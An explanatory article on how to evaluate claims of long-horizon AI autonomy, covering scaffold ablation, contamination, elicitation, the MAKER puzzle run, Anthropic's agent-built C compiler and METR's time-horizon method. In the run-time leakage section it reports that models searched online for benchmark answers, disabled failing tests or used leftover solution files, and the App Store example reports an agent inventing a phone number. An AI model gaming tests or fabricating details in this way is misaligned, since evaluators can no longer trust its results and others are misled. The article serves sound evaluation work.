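# Evaluating long-horizon autonomy in AI systems: scaffold ablation, contamination control and transfer

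## What a claim of long-horizon autonomy says, and what else could explain the result

Long-horizon autonomy is the ability of an AI system to complete a long task without human help. The system has to plan, act, check results and recover from mistakes over many steps that depend on one another. Developers usually claim this ability based on a finished job, such as a working program or a solved puzzle. The finished job is evidence, but several quite different causes can produce it, and evaluating the claim mostly means telling those causes apart.

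The example here is a task that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) included in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study from the research nonprofit METR. The worker has to speed up a slow Python program for testing trades against past data, ideally thirtyfold, by writing CUDA kernels (small routines that run on a graphics processor) without breaking any of the program's existing features. They estimated that this would take a skilled person eight hours.

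Suppose an AI system does the kernel job. The system, called an agent, consists of a model and a scaffold. The model here is a language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold (many sources say "harness") is the software that gives the model the task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps notes and decides when to stop. A minimal scaffold is a plain loop in which the model issues a command, receives the result and issues the next, with few tools and a short general prompt. The token budget caps how much text, counted in word fragments called tokens, the model may read and write in one attempt. The kernel job is a long-horizon task because its steps depend on one another. The agent has to find the slow part, rewrite it, compile it, compare its output with the original's and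 fix the differences, and an early mistake spoils the later steps.

### Three meanings of "long"

People size such tasks in three ways, and the three can come far apart.

Counting dependent steps is the most direct way to measure a task's length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up the number assigned to each word in a list and add the numbers together. They found that GPT-5 could handle 2,176 such steps in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The task is long by this measure, but no step is hard and nothing needs planning. The count also depends on how the task is divided into steps. In the kernel job, a step might be a line of code, a command or a design decision, so step counts from two different tasks are hardly comparable.

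An agent's running time is easier to report but less informative. A run can be long because the server is slow or because the agent repeats steps without making progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

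Human working time, the third measure, is a measure of difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the agent is estimated to finish half the time. In a note for METR (2026), one of the horizon study's main authors explains that the figure stands for the serial human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, and rejects the interpretation, often seen in headlines, that it is how long an AI can work unattended. Because the labour must be serial, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. The measured time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

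### Why length is hard

Assume that every step of a job succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, and that a single error ruins the whole. Then the probability that all *s* steps succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *s* times:

P(success) = *p*^*s*

With *p* = 0.99, a job of 100 steps comes out right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To find the length at which success drops to one half, set *p*^*s* = 0.5 and take logarithms:

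*s* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This gives about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and about 693 at *p* = 0.999. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the job a system can complete about ten times as long, because ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1. Sinha and colleagues derive the same relation and take their title from it, because the improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks very small on a single-step benchmark.

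Under this formula, very long jobs require very low error rates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle run of a million steps. To have an even chance of completing that many steps without a mistake, a system would need an error rate below about seven in ten million per step. Success on such a long job therefore implies either extremely accurate steps or something that catches errors along the way.

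Real agents violate the assumptions in both directions. They often repair errors. If a kernel fails to compile, the agent may lose only a few minutes before continuing the job. METR's staff compared transcripts of an older GPT-4 agent with those of a newer model and found the newer one markedly better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025).

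An agent's errors can also lead to more errors, in which case the formula overestimates its chance of success. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even for the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written-out reasoning, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the chat history at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer, so it probably depends on how the models are run.

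A task's length may itself lower accuracy, even before any error has occurred. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds the next. When the chain stopped at step 24, the model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to step 48, the model got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800. Under the formula, later steps cannot affect earlier ones. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and the task is artificial, but the result held on a second model family.

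How the failure rate changes during realistic tasks is less settled. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits METR's data. After a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that the data cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard jobs can produce the same pattern. If half the jobs have *p* = 0.999 and half have *p* = 0.95, about 51% of runs survive the first 50 steps, and 89% of those survive the next 50. The overall failure rate falls because most runs of the harder jobs have already failed, even though the rate within each job is constant. The objection looks right, and it leaves *p*^*s* as a baseline for measuring departures, with no guarantee that it holds for any particular job.

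### What else could produce the success

Suppose the agent delivers a trading program that runs thirty times faster and passes every check. This could show that the model has a general ability to work alone, which is the explanation its makers will prefer, but at least five others fit the result.

A system may succeed partly because people put part of the solution into its scaffold. The scaffold's prompt might name the slow function or set the order of work, or the scaffold might retry each stage against a test that somebody wrote for that job. Scaffold ablation controls for this by removing or replacing parts of the scaffold while holding the model, tasks and budget fixed, to measure what each part contributed. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the same set of software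 tasks under two scaffolds. Such a gap does not prove that anyone put part of the solution into a scaffold, since better tools for searching and editing files could also produce it. Separating general help from help with one job requires a further test on tasks that nobody tuned the scaffold for.

Alternatively, the model may have seen the answer during training, which is called training contamination. Programmers publish kernels and trading tools, and a model trained on a close copy of the solution could reproduce it with little problem solving. A recall probe tests for this by asking the model for details of a solution without first showing it that solution. The other control is to use tasks whose answers did not exist, or were not public, when training ended. Kwa and colleagues keep most of their tasks private to lower this risk.

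An agent can also find the answer during the attempt, which is run-time leakage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files left in the test environment. In the kernel job, an agent might detect the timing check and fool it without making the program faster. Evaluators can cut off the internet and seal the environment, but they also have to audit what the agent did. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends stating the rules clearly in the task prompt and reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help at scale.

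A fourth possibility is that the skill is genuine but narrow. Months of training on kernel-writing exercises could produce an agent that excels at kernels but fails at a database migration of the same length. Tasks that share rules, structure or method form a problem family, such as the crossword-building tasks of several sizes in Kwa and colleagues' suite. Kwa and colleagues give less weight to tasks from larger families because success within a family is correlated. The control for narrow skill is to test transfer, meaning whether the agent succeeds on families that were not used to train the model or tune the scaffold.

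Finally, the reported result may be one good run picked from many. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, and that one success looks the same as a reliable agent's. To rule this out, evaluators can run each task repeatedly, fix the number of runs beforehand and report every result. METR makes six runs per task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a single run on one of the mixed tasks shows very little.

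None of these controls can replace another. For example, a task written yesterday has no solution in the training data, but its hidden tests may still be in a folder the agent can open.

### What the model can do, and what the agent can do

The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 are compatible because they are scores of two different agents. They seem contradictory only when read as scores of the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that people read a benchmark number as a fact about a model, a benchmark or an agent, and that only the last reading is well defined without further work.

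Whether the whole agent's performance or the model's own contribution matters more depends on the decision being made. A company that wants its trading software sped up cares about the whole agent, and has no reason to mind if a hand-built scaffold accounts for half the result. Somebody who wants to know whether the same model could run a different project without specialists to set it up needs to know what the model contributes.

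A model needs a scaffold to act, so "what the model can do alone" has to mean something like what it can do in a minimal scaffold, or what it can do in each of several. Zhang and colleagues propose two designs. The first runs every model in one disclosed scaffold, which ranks the models only for that scaffold. The second runs each of several models in each of several scaffolds, which takes more runs but shows whether the ranking holds when the scaffold changes.

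They go further and argue that recovery from errors depends on the scaffold and does not improve when the model does. That seems too strong. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering stopped compounding their own errors. Deleting earlier turns from the context, a change to the scaffold, also reduced the problem in models without such training. If changing either the model or the scaffold can reduce the same weakness, we cannot tell from a completed task which one was responsible.

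### Elicitation, and why it pulls against ablation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model cannot do a job when the setup caused it to fail. Elicitation is the search for the setup in which a model performs best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques that include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise one another. It estimates that the gains could match those from five to twenty times more training compute. Anyone who assesses dangerous capabilities without this work will underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

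However, evaluators who tune an agent can end up solving the test for it. Under METR's elicitation guidelines (2024), evaluators improve the agent on separate development tasks and fix spurious failures, meaning those caused by the setup. They must not fix real failures that remain at test time. The International Network's guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It lists tuning on the items used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

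Elicitation adds and adjusts parts of a scaffold until the score stops rising, while ablation removes parts and measures how far the score falls. But the parts depend on each other. If the memory is removed from a scaffold whose prompt tells the model to consult it, the kernel job may fail because the instructions no longer make sense, and that failure is very little evidence about the model. A fair comparison therefore has to elicit the minimal scaffold too, giving it its own prompt and a comparable tuning effort on the development tasks before anyone runs the final test. Even then, success is more conclusive than failure. If the model finishes the job in a plain loop, the elaborate scaffold was not necessary, but if it fails, a better plain loop might still have succeeded.

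## Single showcase runs: a million-step puzzle and a compiler

Developers often support a claim of long-horizon autonomy with one impressive run. In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used a system called MAKER to make more than a million puzzle moves without an error. In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that a team of its Claude agents had written in two weeks. Both groups described their methods in enough detail for readers to ask how much of each success came from the model.

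### MAKER and the Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models do badly at the puzzle when they have to write out the whole list of moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Apple researchers found that advanced reasoning models solved the small versions perfectly and failed completely beyond about eight disks.

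Meyerson and colleagues got past this limit without a better model. They split the puzzle into 1,048,575 separate jobs of one move each. For each move, the scaffold makes a fresh call to the model containing only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. No call includes any earlier moves, so a long history cannot degrade the model's output.

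The scaffold also asks for each move several times and counts the answers as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer has *k* more votes than any other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting. To see how well this works, suppose that one call gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all the wrong calls agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after *n* wrong votes, it has *n* + *k* votes of its own. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as probable as the reversed one, whatever *n* is, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins:

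P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A clean run requires the right answer to win at every step, so the chance of *s* clean steps is this expression raised to the power *s*. At *p* = 0.99, a system without voting has practically no chance of finishing. With *k* = 3 the chance of a clean million steps is about 34%, and with *k* = 4 it is about 99%. The required *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same *p*, a task with a thousand times as many steps needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

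The scaffold also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without counting it as a vote, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long replies and formatting mistakes tend to accompany confused reasoning. In the full run, roughly one in a thousand replies of normal length contained an error, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens.

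The long replies were too rare to change the average much. Discarding them mattered mainly because the voting formula assumes that errors are independent, and some were not. With independent errors, at most one or two moves should have had wrong answers on both of the first two votes, but without the strict filter many more did. Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading one stack from the wrong end. In the sample replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, two wrong answers give the same illegal move and differ only in how they write the resulting position, so the vote counted them as different answers.

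A shared error of this kind can defeat the vote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model in which all the voters on a case sometimes share a failure state with its own error rate. If each call had a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer on just one of the million moves, then by the formula above the right answer would win that move only 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and 16% with *k* = 4, so adding votes would make the result worse. MAKER's success therefore depended on a task in which no such move came up.

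### What people supplied to MAKER

The prompt in the paper's appendix leaves the model very little to decide. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model must move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Following these two instructions solves the puzzle for any even number of disks.

So people supplied the whole method, the division into steps, the exact information each step needs and the number of steps after which to stop. Their format check rejects any position in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice. Because the rule fixes every move, they could work out the right answers beforehand, test several models on a random sample of moves and choose *k* before the main run. Nobody could do this for speeding up a trading program, where much of the difficulty is working out the next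 step.

The run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training to reason at length, and gave it no tools. With *k* = 3, the run took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. On the sampled moves, small models made errors about as rarely as some expensive reasoning models. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

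They tested alternatives to some parts of the scaffold, but not to the most important ones. A simpler voting rule, under which the first answer to reach three votes wins, would also have given a perfect solution. The strict format check led to fewer double errors than a program that tried to repair badly formatted replies. But they report no 20-disk run with larger subtasks, and none in which the model had to find the strategy itself. Their case for one-move subtasks rests mainly on a cost formula. At *p* = 0.99, a call that must make 1,000 moves gets them all right about once in 23,000 tries, so by the formula the full puzzle would cost more than ten thousand times as much as with one-move subtasks.

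Meyerson and colleagues defend supplying the strategy by distinguishing insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out). Most experiments mix the two, so when a model fails, it is unclear which one caused the failure. Giving every call the plan isolates execution. They add that this is the strategy models suggest most often when they are not given one, so the model could probably have come up with the rule itself. Cognizant accurately describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

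This defence is sound, but it limits what the result shows. An unreliable model can do an extremely long job reliably if the job splits into small steps and each step needs only a little information, which somebody has identified in advance. That is a useful finding about scaffolds, but it is hardly evidence of autonomy, because the system had nothing to plan and no way to recover. If a wrong move had won a vote, later calls would have kept applying the rule from the wrong position, with no instruction to look for mistakes.

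The task is also long only in its number of moves. In a few minutes, a programmer can write code that prints all million of them, and Meyerson and colleagues grant that this is easy. They present the result as something no single-agent system could achieve, but that is true only if the agent is not allowed to write a program.

It is less clear how far the method extends to jobs without a known plan. In a first attempt, Meyerson and colleagues let gpt-4.1-mini agents split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on how to split them. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a small step towards planning, and multiplication already has well-known methods.

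Finer division does not always help, either. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested agents on a tax problem divided in five ways, from the broadest subtasks to the narrowest, and found 49, 56, 34, 34 and 46 incorrect runs. Under the narrowest division, 39 of the 46 failures began at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile the others' results. The Towers of Hanoi has no such step, because each position already reflects all the earlier moves.

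### A C compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is Anthropic's own account of its compiler project, written by Carlini, the researcher who ran it. Carlini set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000.

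They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried.

The compiler also has serious faults. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for this stage exceeded 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, instead. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program file, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. Even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. New features and fixes frequently broke working features. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but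 did not fully succeed.

The loop that ran the agents was close to a minimal scaffold. It restarted Claude whenever a session ended, with a prompt to break the problem into small pieces and keep going. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, so that no other agent would take it. No agent directed the others, but Carlini gave some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

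Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. Carlini collected good test suites, wrote scripts to check the compiler on real programs, and watched for the agents' mistakes to design tests that would catch them. When the agents began to break existing features, Carlini added a system that checked new changes against the earlier tests. The tests printed only a few lines to avoid filling the model's context. They also had an option to run only a 1% or 10% sample, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running them.

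The agents needed the most help when they reached the Linux kernel. Each agent can work on a different failure in a test suite with hundreds of them, but compiling the kernel is a single job, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the program could compile more files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the agents fix different bugs at the same time.

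A person worked out why the project had stalled and reorganised it, which is a large part of running any long project. The fix also needed a finished compiler that already did the job correctly, and a team building a new kind of software would have nothing to compare its work with.

Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the page that accompanies the published code, contains only one paragraph written by a human. According to that paragraph, Claude wrote all of the code, and a human wrote tests for it to pass but never worked through bugs with it interactively. This is compatible with Carlini's account, since a person can steer a project through its tests without touching the code. Carlini specified some of the design, including the general form of the compiler's internal code, but not how to build it. Anthropic has not released the prompts, according to *investigating an llm generated c compiler*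 (2026), so outsiders cannot check how much they determined.

### Memory and fitting to the tests

The agents had no internet access, but they may still have remembered an existing solution. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) examines the published code, drawing on long experience with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and Clang, the C compiler built on it. The design resembles LLVM's down to the names of individual instructions. Lattner concludes that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and finds nothing novel in the result.

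The resemblance is real, but it does not show how much the model copied, because compiler courses teach the same design and Lattner learned from GCC when building Clang. A recall probe would help, but neither Carlini nor Lattner reports one. The results Carlini reports for earlier models count against simple recall. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, although those models had presumably seen GCC and LLVM too. However, Carlini does not give the scaffold or budget for those earlier attempts, so changes in either may account for some of the improvement.

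Lattner also suspected that the agents had fitted the compiler to its tests, and expected it to generalise poorly beyond them. Regehr (2026), a specialist in compiler testing, checked this with programs the agents had never seen. Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find miscompilations, where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. An earlier trial had found 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs.

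Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failure to a short example and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no further miscompilation. With 95% confidence, the failure rate on programs of this kind is therefore below about 1 in 67,000.

Regehr points out that agents working only to pass their tests could easily have produced a compiler that needed a redesign before it could handle other programs. This one had basic bugs that an expert would not have left in, but 11 repairs removed all those that the two tools could find. The tools cover only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs outside that part. Still, the small number of repairs is good evidence that the compiler was not merely fitted to its own tests. It does not show whether the agents could have managed a different project, which would require testing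 the agents themselves.

### What one success can prove

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends runs like the compiler project. It argues that nobody can afford to repeat a $20,000 experiment hundreds of times, and that a single run can show what agents can do under favourable conditions before those abilities become common. Carlini likewise wanted to find out what models could "just barely achieve".

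One success is enough to prove that something is possible. MAKER proves that a system built on language models can execute a million dependent steps correctly, however many failed attempts came before it. Likewise, an AI system's correct proof of an open mathematical problem stays correct however many other attempts failed. But a success only shows what the whole setup can do. MAKER gave gpt-4.1-mini the rule for every move and used a vote on every answer, so its result does not show that the model could execute a million moves without the rule and the votes.

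A showcase run also needs a clear definition of success. Anyone can check every move of the puzzle, but the compiler is harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues found that enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw something far below the standard of a professional compiler. The first problem a user reported on the project's public page is titled "Hello world does not compile", after the short program that beginners write first. Anthropic had not stated precisely which ability the project was meant to measure.

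A single success is weak evidence of reliability. If developers make one attempt and report it whatever the result, a success lets them rule out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. A system that works 90% of the time is nine times as likely to produce that success as one that works 10% of the time. These figures don't hold if the developers picked the run from several attempts, and Carlini does not state whether the reported run was the first with Opus 4.6.

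MAKER's run provides more evidence about reliability than the compiler's does, because it consists of a million similar steps. Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on samples and predict how quickly the votes would settle. The number of undecided moves then fell as predicted, except for a few that stayed undecided longer, such as move 10,241. This gives some reason to expect that a second run would also succeed. The compiler project has no comparable unit to count, because its decisions differed greatly in kind and difficulty, and a single bad design decision could have ruined the rest of the work.

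Neither run separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A scaffold ablation, such as rerunning the compiler project without the GCC comparison, would need several runs of each version, since a difference between two runs could be due to luck. Kapoor and colleagues warn against ranking models by such demonstrations for the same reason. Controlled comparisons of scaffolds generally use cheaper tasks.

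Better records can make even one run more informative. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. They defined success as publication, did two dry runs first, recorded every human intervention and released the logs. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent could not find login details it had already received. Setting up the environment took about eight hours of human work. Readers of the logs can also see that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, which they could not have learned from Apple's approval of the app.

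Carlini does not report the number of interventions or the hours spent on the tests. These may be the most important missing figures for a claim about autonomy, because so much of the project's direction came through the tests.

A failure in a single run proves less than a success. When Carlini wrote that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities, the assembler and linker were among its unfinished parts. According to the project's later documentation, both work without GCC and have compiled PostgreSQL, which then passed all 237 of its regression tests. Claude wrote that documentation, except for a paragraph in which a human warns that the rest may contain false claims. If the documentation is right, the same model got past one of its reported limits with more work.

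## Task suites measured in human working time

MAKER and the compiler project each produced one success on one job. In a task suite, an agent attempts many jobs of different lengths, each more than once, and evaluators count both successes and failures. METR built the best-known suite of this kind and uses it to estimate agents' time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks from three collections. SWAA contains short software tasks, HCAST supplies most of the tasks that take people between one minute and 16 hours, and RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

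To measure how long its tasks take skilled people, METR hires contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow worker distorts the result less than in an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR could not get usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

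METR then tests the agents. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, then runs every test task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Each run has a token limit and a time limit. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers check the flagged runs and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

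The last step is to fit a curve. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people *t* minutes. METR assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how strong the agent is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. A program finds the α and β that best fit the observed successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family. At *p* = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At *p* = 0.8 they are ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β) minutes.

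METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie close to a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at each of three task lengths and succeeds in 80 runs on half-hour tasks, 50 on two-hour tasks and 20 on eight-hour tasks. The odds of success are then 4, 1 and 1/4. They halve each time the task length doubles, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the odds at a length of *t* minutes are 120/*t*. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve predicts a 33% success rate on four-hour tasks, which the agent never attempted.

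Suppose a new version of the agent does equally well on the two shorter lengths but succeeds in 40 of the 100 runs on eight-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises to about three and a quarter hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about 21 minutes, even though the new version is no worse at any length. This happens because the curve has only two parameters, so fitting the higher success rate on eight-hour tasks also changes the curve at shorter lengths.

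METR acknowledges this problem and says a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the simple one partly because the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought, and partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand. METR's 80% horizons may be off by an order of magnitude, according to Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an agent for real work, because an 80% success rate matters more to them than a 50% one. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

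### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and uses estimates for the other 26. The long tasks separate the strongest models, so the scale is least certain in the range used to compare them.

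Re-estimating older models' horizons on the new suite shows how much the estimates can depend on the choice of tasks. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
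| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had no new estimates for the earliest models and reused the old ones.

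METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. That explanation seems fair, but it also means that a modest revision, which kept most of the old tasks, shortened the estimated recent doubling time by about a fifth.

### When models outgrow the suite

A suite can measure an agent only while the agent still fails many of its tasks. By early 2026 this was becoming a problem. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.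 With so few failures on long tasks, the estimated task length at which success drops to 50% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's own checks found the same weakness. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR researcher Alexander Barry, describes a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values when the curve is fitted. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Barry also gave every model the same β, which, according to Nguyen and Fithian, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's standard method. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its graph in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

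METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also tested research judgment, where models did less well.

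A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the long-run rate of 196 days. Growth was also faster than Cotra forecast in January 2026, when she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. If a working week is 40 hours, models had reached 40 hours by November.

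Longer tasks let a suite measure stronger models, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours, and METR can use only the successful attempts. Suites with tasks that last weeks will therefore tend to rely on estimated times, as Time Horizon 1.1 already does for most of its long tasks.

### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* with a smooth curve, shared by all models, that can rise steeply or stay flat but never fall. They also built a fuller version using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In this version, two tasks that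 take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a model.

They found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. A model therefore has to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

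A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on data left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than the shared-β method on all 12 measures. The difference was too small to be sure of for most individual models, and the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

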